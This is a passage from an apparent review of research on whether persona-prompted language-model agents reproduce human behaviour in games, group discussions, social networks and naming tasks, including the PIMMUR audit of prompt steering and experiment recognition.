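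The variant that combines a persona with an instruction to maximise payoffs could be especially informative, but the count does not separate results by wording. If Qwen reached equilibria with this variant as often as it did without personas, the instruction would explain the change better than the removal of the persona. If it still failed, there would be a stronger case that the persona caused the failures.

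According to the paper, even the condition without personas kept the role labels Industrialist, Government, Activist and Citizen. The actions also had suggestive descriptions, such as "Maximize profit via lax pollution controls", so a model could easily work out which action a respectable company was supposed to take. Calling the players 1 to 4 and the actions A and B would remove these cues.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge that the small models they used may be unable to process a table of 16 outcomes. A failure to reach an equilibrium may therefore reflect weak reasoning rather than the influence of an assigned role. The tragedy results also rest on only 12 scenarios, each run five times. The researchers used a low temperature, which limits the randomness in a model's answers, so the repeats probably resembled one another, and the 60 runs provide less evidence than 60 different scenarios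 would.

### Role-consistent is not human-like

No people played this game, so the study cannot show whether the personas made the agents more human-like. The agents' failure to reach an equilibrium is not evidence that the personas did. People often depart from equilibrium play, but so do agents that choose at random. Four random agents would reach any particular outcome in 1/16 of runs (6.25%), close to Qwen 7B's 6.7% in the tragedy scenarios with hidden payoffs.

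At most, the study shows role-consistent behaviour. A campaigning activist and a regulating government fit the common image of their roles, but an industrialist who produces cleanly at a loss is harder to classify. In one run with hidden payoffs, set during a severe economic crisis, the industrialist played by Qwen 7B recognised that polluting was more profitable in the short term but chose clean production, citing sustainability and "corporate responsibility". This fits the image of an executive in a company's sustainability report, but not that of one who puts profit first, and his persona includes a preference for profitability.

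The Assistant persona may also explain this result, as it may explain the shared politeness of the agents in Smallville. The industrialist, government, activist and citizen all leaned toward the green action. Even without assigned personas, the models reached the green transition in 15% to 27% of tragedy runs when the payoffs were hidden, so the assigned personas may have strengthened an existing tendency.

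Human data would help separate these explanations, but researchers would first have to decide which people to compare the agents with. Students paid to play an industrialist would also be role-playing, and might choose differently from people who run factories. If the simulation is meant to predict how industry responds to a carbon tax, the relevant comparison is with the people who run factories. A match with the students would only show that the agents' choices fit the students' idea of an industrialist.

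### Twenty personas in Split or Steal

The environmental game study compared one persona prompt per role with one prompt without personas. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 personas in the same role. Its game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 3 points if both split and 1 point if both steal. If only one steals, that player gets 5 points and the other gets nothing.

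The 20 characters are Portuguese and have short biographies. Beatriz believes the best of people, Tiago does whatever gives him the greatest advantage, and Hugo takes revenge if someone betrays him. Four small open models played each character for 15 rounds, at two temperature settings for the dialogue. Before every choice, the agent exchanged messages in Portuguese with a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini, whose prompt gave it no personality or strategy.

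Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one player exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Leon and colleagues sorted the characters into five groups, and mutual splitting was the most common outcome in every group. The differences between the groups mostly fit their descriptions. Trusting and principled characters cooperated most consistently, while self-interested and analytical ones exploited their partners more often, but the analytical group has only two members, and one is a student who loves to gamble.

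Play also depended heavily on the model. Phi4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most sessions. Each model played 40 sessions, and only 16 of those had characters from the trusting and principled groups, so some sessions with other characters must also have had a split in every round. Gemma 3 12B and a small Gemma 4 model varied their play more. Some of their sessions resembled tit for tat, in which a player copies the partner's last move. Others resembled grim trigger, in which a player splits until the partner steals and then steals in every remaining round.

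This study had no human players and no prompt without a persona, so it cannot measure whether personas moved the models' behaviour toward that of humans or away from their default. It also provides weaker evidence that agents ignore incentives. Stealing always earns more points in a single round, but over 15 rounds, two players who always split earn 45 points each, compared with 15 if they always steal. An agent can therefore have an incentive to split if doing so keeps its partner cooperating.

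Some of the cooperation may also come from the game's setup. Ministral often announced its decision at the end of its message, before its partner had chosen. The partner, GPT-4.1 mini, had no fixed strategy and could respond to each character's tone, so the persona's effect on the agent is hard to separate from its effect on the partner. In the trust games described earlier, personas that directly told chatbots to be selfish or unselfish had clearer effects.

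### The same game in different stories

In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) varied the story around a one-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Split or Steal. The stories covered ten topics, from sport to global politics in the fifth century. The setting was real or imaginary, and the other player was an ally, an enemy or a neutral acquaintance. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 short stories for each of the 60 combinations and was told to describe the consequences in words rather than give a payoff table.

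The table shows how often three models cooperated in some of these contexts.

| Context | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global politics, 21st century | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| Social events | 66% | 48% | 45% |
| Sport | 50% | 44% | 26% |
| Business in the United States | 43% | 38% | 30% |

GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases and with enemies in 44%. It cooperated in 59% of cases in both real and imaginary settings, but these averages hid some of the largest effects. In stories about allies in the fifth century, its cooperation fell from 98% in real settings to 37% in imaginary ones. Models often identified the game as a prisoner's dilemma in their explanations, but their choices varied just as much when they did.

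These differences are not purely effects of context, because the stories also assign the model a character, such as the head of the International Monetary Fund or the tennis player Rafael Nadal. Changing the story from politics to sport therefore changes the role as well as the setting.

The incentives were not always constant either. In one published story, the emperor Theodosius II and the king of Persia each choose between building an army and investing in the economy. They achieve moderate growth whether both build armies or both invest. In a prisoner's dilemma, one of these outcomes would have to be better for both players. If other stories contain similar errors, some of the variation comes from different incentives rather than from framing. The order of the options also affected decisions. Swapping labels A and B changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude, and in 21%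 for GPT-4o.

A model whose choices change with the story may still be behaving like a person. Robinson and Burden cite experiments in which the framing of a prisoner's dilemma changed how people played. To find out whether the models respond as people do, researchers would have to give people the same stories and compare the direction and size of each effect.

### Which models resist framing?

All three studies found behaviour that payoffs alone would not predict, as well as large differences between models. They do not identify a model family that reliably resists framing. Llama 3.1 8B had the steadiest equilibrium rates in the environmental game, but the larger Llama 3.3 70B varied most between topics in the prisoner's dilemma. Without personas, Mistral 7B's equilibrium rate in the green scenarios fell by almost half when the prompt showed the payoffs instead of hiding them, while Ministral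 3B, from the same developer, chose to split almost regardless of its assigned character. The tasks differ too much to show whether size, training or the game itself explains these differences.

Steady behaviour can also have little to do with incentives. Phi4 might split in every round because it calculates that cooperation earns more points over 15 rounds, or because it splits whatever the rewards are. Changing only the story cannot distinguish these explanations. A researcher also needs to change only the payoffs, for example by raising the reward for stealing from 5 points to 50. A model that follows incentives should respond to the new payoffs but not to a new story.

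## Do groups of role-playing agents behave like human groups?

Researchers build simulations such as GovSim to learn what a group does, and a group can go wrong even when each of its members resembles a person. Suppose 25 people estimate how many tons of fish are in the lake, and each is typically off by 10 tons. If their errors are independent, high and low guesses partly cancel, and the average of all 25 is typically off by only 2 tons. Agents that run on the same model tend to err in the same direction, so less of the error cancels:

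typical error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here σ is the typical error of one estimate, n is the number of estimates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 25 agents' estimates is off by 7.2 tons, and the average of a million would still be off by 7.1. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this, because a single agent is as accurate as a single person.

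Interaction adds a further problem because each agent's output becomes part of the other agents' prompts. Suppose two fishermen disagree by 10 tons about the right catch, and after every conversation each moves 10% of the way toward the other's view. Their gap is 8 tons after one conversation and 5.1 tons after three. If the agents representing them move 20% each time, the agents' gap is 6 tons after one conversation and 2.2 tons after three. After the first conversation, each agent's view is only 1 ton away from its fisherman's. After ten, the fishermen still disagree by 1.1 tons, while the agents have practically agreed.

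### Discussions among four strangers

To measure such effects, researchers need data from human groups that shows who read what. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, collected such data from people in the United States. After removing incomplete sessions, they had 2,788 participants in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 disputed statements, such as "Angels are real" or "Euthanasia can be justified".

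Participants first gave a private opinion, from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree), and a reason for it. They then met each of the other three members once. In each round, both partners wrote a short, tweet-style public post and chatted for four minutes. At the end, everyone gave a private opinion again.

Each agent stood in for one participant. Its prompt began "Role play this person" and listed details such as age, education, income, party, religious views and occupation, followed by the participant's initial opinion, reason and first post. The prompt also told the agent that it was alone in its room and could not look anything up.

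Chuang and colleagues ran the agents in two ways. In next-message prediction, an agent read the real human conversation and wrote only the participant's next message. In the full simulation, the agents started from the first posts and continued the discussion on their own, so their prompts gradually filled with one another's messages. GPT-5 mini rated the opinion in each post on the six-point scale, and its ratings matched those of human raters in about 90% of cases.

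The researchers measured the error in each opinion, in each participant's change of opinion, and in each group's convergence. They defined convergence as the change in the standard deviation of the group's opinions:

ΔSD = SD of final opinions − SD of starting opinions

For example, if four members start at 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the members at 1 and 6 each move one step inward, the standard deviation falls from 2.06 to 1.50, so ΔSD is −0.56.

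### Premature convergence

The table shows the average ΔSD in the full simulation. The fine-tuned versions received additional training on conversations from other human groups.

| Source | Posts | Posts, fine-tuned | Private opinions | Private opinions, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.085 | – | −0.096 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.179 | −0.106 | −0.345 | −0.062 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −0.326 | −0.145 | −0.579 | −0.080 |
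| Mistral 7B | −0.348 | −0.118 | −0.476 | −0.222 |

People's disagreement hardly shrank during the discussion. The private opinions of agents given only the role-play prompt converged about four to six times as much as people's did. Researchers call it premature convergence when agents agree sooner or more completely than people do in the same discussion.

The evidence that agents converge more than people is weaker for Llama's public posts. The difference between Llama and people is smaller than either standard error (0.14 for Llama and 0.17 for people), and in a separate test on other topics, Llama's posts converged no more than people's. But in a check on 39 groups, the average distance between two members' posts fell by 0.41 points for Llama and by 0.07 for people. Human raters also found more convergence among the agents in a sample of 20 groups.

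Much of the difference arises because people with strong opinions often kept them, while Llama's agents moved toward the middle of the scale, and some moved past it. One participant was certain that news organisations report badly on the government, and was still certain after three conversations, including one in which a partner used insults. The Llama agent playing this participant had constructive conversations with its partners about transparency and fact-checking, wrote that it had changed its mind, and ended at the opposite extreme of the scale.

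Both people and agents tended to move toward their first partner's view, but Llama's agents did so more strongly than people did. Errors were larger in the full simulation than in next-message prediction, as we would expect if mistakes build up when agents respond to one another.

Accurate individual predictions do not prevent the problem. Chuang and colleagues also tested the DeGroot model, a classical rule under which people move a fixed fraction of the way toward someone else's opinion. The fraction that best predicted people's posts was about 14%, yet groups following this rule converged by −0.37, even more than Llama's. This is probably because the rule includes only the pull toward agreement, while people also change their minds in ways unrelated to their partner, which keeps a group's opinions spread out.

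### Toward the partner or toward the model?

In an older study, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) attributed the agents' agreement to the model's own leanings. They generated life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats and had these characters debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They gave another agent only the sentence "You are an American" and treated its ratings as the model's default view.

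With GPT-3.5, the partisans drifted toward this default, even when the default agent did not take part. Two Republicans who debated each other also became more moderate. By contrast, Taubenfeld and colleagues cite a study of Labour and Conservative supporters in England in which discussion among like-minded people increased polarisation. The team then trained Mistral 7B on answers the model had written while playing a Republican. After this training, the agents, including the Democrats, shifted toward Republican views, although their life stories had not changed.

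Chuang and colleagues later found excessive agreement in newer models too, this time by comparing each agent with a real person. They linked it to the partner's influence, while the other explanation is that agents drift toward the model's default view. These explanations can be told apart when two agents share a view that differs from the default. If agents only follow their partners, both should keep that view, but the Republicans in the older debates changed theirs.

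The newer data also suggest that partners' influence explains only part of how the agents' opinions changed. In the 39-group check, people's private opinions shifted by 0.36 points toward disagreeing with the statements, while those of Llama's agents shifted by 0.14 points toward agreeing. Partners' influence could explain why the agents' opinions ended up closer together, but not why their average moved in the opposite direction from people's, because the average stays the same if partners influence each other equally.

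### Do better prompts or fine-tuning help?

Telling an agent what its character thinks helps it keep disagreeing. When Chuang and colleagues removed the participant's initial opinion and first post from GPT-4o mini's prompt, convergence roughly doubled, from −0.28 to −0.57 for posts and from −0.32 to −0.59 for private opinions. Even with this information, the agents converged far more than people usually did, and changing the temperature did not fix this.

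Fine-tuning worked better, bringing all three models closer to the human level of convergence, as the table shows. For Llama, the training data consisted of about 17,000 human messages, each paired with the prompt an agent would have received at that point. The gains were less complete on topics missing from the training data. On those topics, the private opinions of Qwen's agents converged by −0.298 with fine-tuning and −0.673 without it, compared with −0.081 for people.

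A group can also converge by the right amount while its members hold the wrong opinions. Fine-tuning cut Llama's average error in simulating a participant's final private opinion from 1.8 points to 1.0, which is still large on a six-point scale. Chuang and colleagues also used messages from the test groups to choose which version of the fine-tuned Llama to keep, so the fine-tuned model's results may be slightly too favourable.

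A realistic opinion also doesn't guarantee a realistic conversation. In the discussion about news organisations, the fine-tuned agent kept its participant's view to the end, as the real person had. But in the second round, it and its partner sent each other nearly the same message three times in a row. A measure that records only opinions would miss this repetition. Such breakdowns were probably uncommon, since about 95% of the fine-tuned model's responses passed a check for relevance and coherence.

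### Dungeons & Dragons

The human participants in *DEBATE* spoke for themselves, while their agents played a role. Dungeons & Dragons offers a closer comparison because human players also act as characters. The abstracts *Personas in Groups* and *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* describe the same study, in which researchers analysed 985 human games and then had language models replay seven games with the same characters, opening scenario and turn order. These seven games had five to seven players and lasted 69 to 502 turns.

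The researchers tried several prompting conditions, including simple personas, and measured creativity and group cohesion from the text. The agents' games were more cohesive and less creative than the human ones, even when the agents had simple personas. This resembles premature convergence, although getting along in an adventure differs from agreeing on a disputed statement.

The results are preliminary, according to both abstracts, and seven games are a small sample. The cohesion may also have a simpler explanation. When one model writes for every player, the players tend to use similar words, which could raise a text-based score even while their characters are quarrelling. Running each player on a different model would help test this.

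### When detail produces a caricature

In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) found that adding detail to personas can have drawbacks, even though it is an obvious remedy when simple ones are not enough. They simulated a social network similar to Twitter, with 500 agents running on GPT-4o mini. They took the personas from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. One persona is a data analyst from California who is "slightly liberal" and a strong Democrat, likes wine tasting and voted for Joe Biden. It also lists what she loves, including scientists and journalists, and what she hates, including Donald Trump. The program wrote that a person loves something if they had rated it above 90 out of 100.

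At each step, an agent read ten posts, five of which came from an algorithm that favoured the opposing party. It could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. After reposting, it read the author's biography and decided whether to follow them. Michailidis and Santos measured segregation with the E-I index:

E-I = (ties between parties − ties within parties) / (all ties)

A network scores −1 on the index if it has no ties between parties, and 0 if it has equal numbers of ties between and within parties. With the full personas, almost no ties crossed party lines. An earlier study of real Twitter users found that 20% to 33% of ties did, which corresponds to an index between −0.60 and −0.34.

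The researchers then removed the lists of loves and hates, the party label and the past vote from the description, one after another. The agents remained liberal or conservative and kept their views on which problems the country faces. Deleting these details only from the public biographies had no significant effect. Deleting them from the agents' own prompts led to significantly more ties across parties and fewer extra reposts for partisan agents, so the segregation came mainly from what each agent read about itself.

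Michailidis and Santos argue that such agents are caricatures because they treat each statement about themselves as an instruction. A real voter who loves her party may still follow a member of the other one for his jokes. An agent's behaviour can therefore be exaggerated even when its description is accurate. Similarly, agents told to be biased in Pilli and Nallur's experiment were biased almost everywhere.

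These results are preliminary, and more ties across parties do not necessarily make a network more human-like. In an evenly split population, agents that followed others at random would form about half of their ties across party lines, well above the human range. Removing details could therefore replace a caricature with an agent that hardly cares about politics. The human figure is only a rough target because it comes from a real platform with a different feed.

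Detailed personas worked better in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers as *DEBATE*. It used agents to repeat an experiment in which groups of people from the same party became more accurate after exchanging estimates. Agents with detailed personas also became more accurate, but the improvement tended to be smaller when the personas lacked detail or the agents reasoned step by step. Fine-tuning on human data made the groups behave more like human groups, even on new questions.

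These findings are compatible if more detail makes an agent hold more firmly to its assigned position. That would help when agents otherwise agree too easily, as in *DEBATE*, and hurt when they already follow a party line too strictly. A researcher therefore cannot judge the right amount of detail from the prompt alone, and needs human data on the group outcome the simulation is meant to predict.

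### Agreeing on what to call things

People who talk repeatedly about the same thing settle on a short name for it. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, using tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. One partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out of a grid of ten. They swapped roles every turn, and each figure came up five times over 50 turns. The researchers compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 agents, and mixed pairs in which the person was not told what kind of partner they had.

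Jones and colleagues measured whether a pair reused its words by comparing each description with the previous one of the same figure. They divided the number of words that appeared in both descriptions by the total number of distinct words across the two. "Ice skater" and "the ice skater" share two of three distinct words, so their overlap is 0.67.

| Pair | Correct picks at the start | Correct picks at the end | Words per description at the end | Word overlap at the end |
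|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 0.43 |
| Two GPT-5 agents | 56% | 99% | 56 | About twice as high as for people |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 | 0.30 |

Human pairs began with descriptions of about 20 words and soon needed only a few, mostly using analogies such as calling a figure an ice skater. GPT-5 pairs described triangles and angles at length and shortened their descriptions by only two words, but they repeated them so consistently that they almost never failed. Mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 improved a little but remained the least accurate. The person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. With a human partner, GPT-5 also did not favour descriptions that had worked before, although it did with another copy of itself.

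In a second experiment, some GPT-5 agents received a "Humanlike" prompt with instructions to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and make them shorter as the game went on. With this prompt, mixed pairs used about as few words as human pairs. GPT-5 now reused successful descriptions more often than unsuccessful ones, and 59% of its partners believed it was human, up from 12% with the default prompt. Accuracy improved slightly, but accuracy and word overlap both stayed well below the levels of human pairs.

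Two copies of GPT-5 with this prompt were concise, accurate and consistent. A simulation with only agents would therefore have shown all the usual signs of people forming a convention. The difference appeared only when agents were paired with humans. The shortening in particular is poor evidence of human-like adaptation, because the prompt asked for it and the researchers had adjusted the wording until pairs of agents produced a human-looking curve.

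Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways, as two copies of one model do but a person and a model may not. The experiment tested only one model, and its prompt prescribed a style but gave the agent no name or biography, so it did not test a full persona. Much larger populations of agents can also settle on shared names, although researchers disagree about whether the agents form these conventions or recognise the game.

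### Which features of human groups do agents reproduce?

Style is the easiest feature to reproduce, since a prompt can specify the length and tone of a message. Agents also match some group averages, such as the gain in accuracy reported in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*. But people become more accurate by combining what each of them knows, while agents might do so because they move toward an answer that the model was already likely to give and that happens to be correct.

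Whether the outcome matches that of a human group also depends on the model. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), 748 people in groups elected leaders, with their demographic details visible in some conditions and hidden in others. When researchers simulated the same groups, GPT and Gemini came closer to the human results, including people's biases. Claude compensated for these biases, so its elections depended more on merit but were less human-like. Developers might prefer this behaviour in a product, but it makes Claude less suitable for predicting real elections.

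Role-play prompts do not reliably reproduce the spread of opinions or the persistence of disagreement. Fine-tuning on human conversations has narrowed both gaps in short discussions among four people. How people adapt to a particular partner seems harder to imitate, as the tangram game shows. If five simulated fishermen quickly agree to take 10 tons each, that is weak evidence that a real crew would do the same, because role-playing agents tend to agree quickly anyway.

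## Do human-like patterns emerge, or are they recalled or prompted?

Even if real crews also settled on 10 tons each, the match would not explain why the five simulated fishermen chose that amount. They may have reached it by reacting to one another's catches and arguments. The researcher may have written in the prompt that fishermen take good care of their lake. Or the model may have recognised the lake as a tragedy of the commons, a standard problem in economics textbooks, and supplied the textbook solution.

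Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the simulation. The table shows what each one predicts.

| Change to the simulation | Interaction produced the pattern | The prompt asked for the pattern | The model recalled a known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence that describes the behaviour | Pattern remains | Pattern disappears | Pattern remains |
| Stop agents from seeing what the others do | Pattern disappears | Pattern remains | Pattern mostly remains |
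| Make the study harder to recognise | Pattern remains | Pattern remains | Pattern weakens |
| Change the rules so that the known ending no longer makes sense | Pattern changes with the rules | Pattern remains | Known ending still appears |

The causes can combine. For example, a model may have learned in training that restraint is sensible, but its agents may still have to talk to agree on a number.

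### An audit of 576 simulations

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* examines how well published simulations rule out such alternatives. The researchers searched four databases for papers from December 2022 to May 2026 and found 576 relevant studies in 350 papers. They checked each study against six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

| Principle | What it requires | What counted as compliance | Studies that complied |
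|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | Agents had at least one of six kinds of personal information, such as a biography or a role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to what other agents actually do | One agent's output affected another agent, through messages or a shared environment | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time | Agents acted more than once and carried some record forward | 83.5% |
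| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not push agents toward the expected result | Fewer than three of six language models found steering in the prompt | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents do not know what the experiment is testing | Fewer than three of six language models identified the experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on data from people | The study compared its results with human data | 36.1% |

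Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six principles, and 91.1% broke at least one. The other 6.5% had no known violation, but their papers left out information needed to check every principle. The percentages in the table exclude cases where information was missing. The researchers consider these percentages upper bounds, because unpublished prompts may well have something wrong with them.

Some of the coding is more lenient than the principle behind it. A shared occupation is enough to satisfy Profile, so GovSim's five fishermen would pass even though they differ only in name. A study satisfies Realism by comparing its agents with people, even if the two differ.

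For Unawareness, the researchers measured experiment recognition, a model's ability to tell from the prompt which known study or game it has been placed in. They gave the original instructions of each study to six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They then told the models to forget those instructions, infer what the user wanted to find out, and name the social phenomenon under study. Other models judged whether the answers were right.

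On average, the models recognised the experiment in 65.2% of cases. The rate was 91.2% for public goods and common-pool resource games, a group that includes the fishing lake, and 95.2% for bargaining, ultimatum and dictator games. It was 25% for open-ended societies of agents similar to Smallville, though this group contained just ten studies.

In an earlier pilot with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4, the recognition rate was 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the increase to more capable models. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, which the researchers had selected differently. Testing the older models on all 576 studies would show how much of the increase comes from the models.

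The test also reveals that there may be something to recognise. An agent that only has to choose how much to catch might never recall the tragedy of the commons, or might recall it without changing its choice. The 65.2% therefore measures how often recall is possible, not how often it produced a result.

The figures for steering are less certain. On average, the six models flagged unnecessary steering in 50.6% of prompts, but GPT-5.6 flagged it in 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 27%. Agreement between the models and human judges on 33 simulations averaged 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models also tended to flag personality traits that the human judges accepted.

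### Two patterns that depended on the prompt

The researchers then repeated five published experiments, first with the original design and then with a version that followed their principles. One was from *From Skepticism to Acceptance*, a study by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) of how belief in fake news spreads. In the reproduction, 30 agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two started with a false story. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talked to three others, reflected on what it had heard and decided whether to believe the story.

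In the original prompt, the researchers told agents that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that the agents "should demonstrate a similar tendency". At the end of the simulation, 56.1% of agents believed the story with this instruction, compared with 32.8% without it. Agents given the instruction repeated it in their reasoning before endorsing the story. Without it, agents often required independent verification, and they used basic geography to reject a false claim about hurricanes at the equator.

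Deleting a sentence from a prompt also changes its wording, which can affect the results by itself. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, had language-model agents reproduce classical models of opinion change, and found that the results shifted with minor changes in wording and even blank space. The PIMMUR researchers therefore repeated the fake-news experiment with rephrased prompts. Removing the bias instruction still lowered belief by 16.1 percentage points, so the effect doesn't depend on one wording.

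The instruction explains much of the original result, but a third of the agents still believed the story without it. The experiment cannot show whether the agents behaved more like people with or without the instruction, because it did not measure how many people would believe the same stories after similar conversations. Agents that check every claim against what they learned in training may be less gullible than a human group.

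The other example concerns social balance. In the 1940s, the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that people prefer certain patterns of friendship in groups of three. Three friends are balanced, and so are two friends with a common enemy. A group is unbalanced if one person's two friends hate each other, and that person should feel pressure to take sides. A later version of the theory also counts three mutual enemies as balanced.

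*Large Language Models Can Achieve Social Balance* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) had tested whether agents move toward such patterns. The original prompt told an agent how it felt about two others and how one of them felt about the other, then asked, "Will your new opinion of Individual j be negative or positive?" In the redesigned version, the agents had names and personalities and learned about one another's relationships through group conversations. They described their opinions in their own words, and a program classified each description as positive or negative.

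The researchers ran Llama 3 70B ten times from each of 64 starting positions. Outcomes were balanced in 60.7% of runs with the original prompt and 34.4% with the new design. Agents with the original prompt often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning, which is direct evidence of recall. With the new design, an agent whose two friends were enemies usually noticed the tension but stayed friends with both.

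The researchers also tested the changes separately. Letting the agents interact made almost no difference by itself. Adding personalities lowered the share of balanced outcomes by 14 points, and hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered it by 26. But they hid the purpose partly by no longer telling agents who liked whom. An agent that does not know its two friends are enemies has no reason to take sides, so some of the drop may have occurred because agents lacked this information, rather than because they no longer recognized the experiment.

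Some balance also remained. If a friendship or enmity counts only when both sides feel it, five of the 64 possible states (7.8%) are balanced, so 34.4% is still far more than random opinions would produce.

### The other three reproductions

In a version of the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. Deleting the instruction to pass it on "as accurately as possible" made the message's meaning drift faster. Whether this instruction is a flaw depends on what human players are told. If they receive it too, it is part of the task, and deleting it makes the agents harder to compare with people.

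In a study of herd behaviour, GPT-4o mini gave up its own answer less often when it had to learn other agents' opinions through conversation than in the original setup, where it saw a list of their answers. This result also fits more than one explanation, because a list of eight answers is easier to recognise as a conformity experiment than a conversation is, and it also gives clearer information.

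The pattern persisted in the fifth experiment, which was about how friendships form. In many social networks, a few people have far more connections than everyone else, and one explanation is that newcomers prefer to connect with people who are already popular. In the original study, De Marzo and colleagues showed each newcomer how many connections the others had. In the new version, newcomers talked to everyone and chose friends based on their impressions. Both versions, with 300 agents each, produced a few very popular agents.

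This result suggests that the pattern does not depend on revealing the theory in the prompt, but the cause may have changed. Agents that cannot see popularity may all prefer the same friendly personalities because they run on the same model. De Marzo and colleagues had also obtained a few very popular agents when newcomers knew only the others' names, which supports this explanation. A human-like pattern can therefore emerge from interaction for different reasons than it does in people.

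The five experiments cannot show how many of the 576 results would hold up in a similar test, because the researchers chose studies that had published complete code, made claims about human behaviour, and broke either Minimal-Control or Unawareness. The reproductions also used older models, whereas the 65.2% recognition rate comes from models released in 2026.

### When does a persona become an instruction?

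Two of the principles can conflict. Profile requires agents to have different personalities and values, which affect what they do. Minimal-Control forbids the researcher from putting the expected behaviour into the prompt. A selfish persona could therefore satisfy Profile but break Minimal-Control.

*The PIMMUR Principles* offers a rule for telling them apart. A piece of text breaks Minimal-Control if the simulation could run without it but the reported phenomenon would probably disappear. The instruction to show confirmation bias clearly breaks Minimal-Control, because the fake-news simulation ran without it and belief fell. The research question matters too, as in the earlier example of highly selfish players in a public goods game.

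The removal rule is harder to apply to the voter personas in Michailidis and Santos's simulated social network. Deleting loves and hates, party labels and past votes from the personas led to more ties across party lines, so by the rule these details are at least partly steering. But they also describe a real voter's answers, and deleting them removes the kind of differences that Profile is meant to preserve.

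The answer in this case depends on the study's claim. If the claim is that the network's algorithm divides people, the personas largely determine the result in advance. If the question is how people with strong party loyalties choose whom to follow, those loyalties belong in the prompt, though the agents may still exaggerate them.

The audit did not fully apply its own rule. The researchers instructed the models that checked the prompts to accept persona traits, including aggressiveness. A negotiation study could therefore make every agent aggressive, report that negotiations turn hostile, and still pass. The researchers acknowledge that the most accurate method would be to delete each suspicious sentence and rerun the experiment, which was impractical for 576 studies. A team running a single simulation would usually need only one more set of runs to do this.

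### Cooperation without an instruction to cooperate

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to exclude both instruction and recall in *Shall We Team Up*. To see whether competing agents would discover the benefits of cooperation by themselves, they left out instructions such as "you may cooperate" and terms such as "price war" that could reveal the simulation's purpose. Most of their experiments used GPT-4.

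In one scenario, two firms set prices for similar products over hundreds of rounds. The competitive price (the Nash equilibrium) was 6, and the cartel price, which maximises their joint profit, was 8. When the firms could not communicate, their prices settled around 7 by round 400. When they could, they discussed pricing early, began raising prices after about 30 rounds, and ended up near 8.

The researchers then took the first 400 rounds of a run with communication and continued it for 200 rounds without any. Prices fell to between 7 and 8. This is good evidence that communication had kept prices near the cartel level, because if the agents had simply remembered a solution, prices should have stayed there. But communication does not explain all of the cooperation, since firms that never communicated also kept their prices above the competitive level.

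Another scenario was the beauty contest, a guessing game that economists named after a comparison by John Maynard Keynes. Each of 24 players chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is 33. If the others also reason this far and choose 33, the best choice is 22, and each further step of reasoning brings it closer to 0.

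The agents' choices moved closer together after they talked, which Wu and colleagues interpret as cooperation. When explicitly told to cooperate, all agents chose the same number after one round of discussion. They agreed more slowly without this instruction, which suggests that the normal prompt had not simply told them to agree. With Claude 3 Sonnet, though, the choices moved apart again after the first round.

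Without communication, the agents' choices resembled those of about 61,000 people who had played the game for *The New York Times*. Both groups chose 33 most often, with smaller peaks around 0, 22, 50 and 66. This match covers only play without communication, as there were no human data for the discussions in which the agents began to cooperate. The newspaper published its results in 2015, and the reasoning behind 33 and 22 is well known, so GPT-4 could have learned both in training.

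In the last scenario, 100 agents had to leave a room through three exits during an earthquake. After 15 rounds, 49 agents had escaped when they could communicate and 51 when they could not. After 30 rounds, the counts were 92 and 88. These differences are small and come from five runs, so they are weak evidence that cooperation helped.

Wu and colleagues also argue that recall cannot explain the pricing results, because a model that remembered the best price would have chosen it immediately, whereas the firms needed about 200 rounds. This rules out a model that simply looks up the answer, but the model could still be reproducing a familiar story about rivals who gradually learn to trust each other, which also starts slowly. The researchers write that removing all learned shortcuts from a language model is not feasible.

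### The naming game

The most detailed dispute about recall concerns an experiment without personas. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how agents come to share a name for something. In its naming game, the program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

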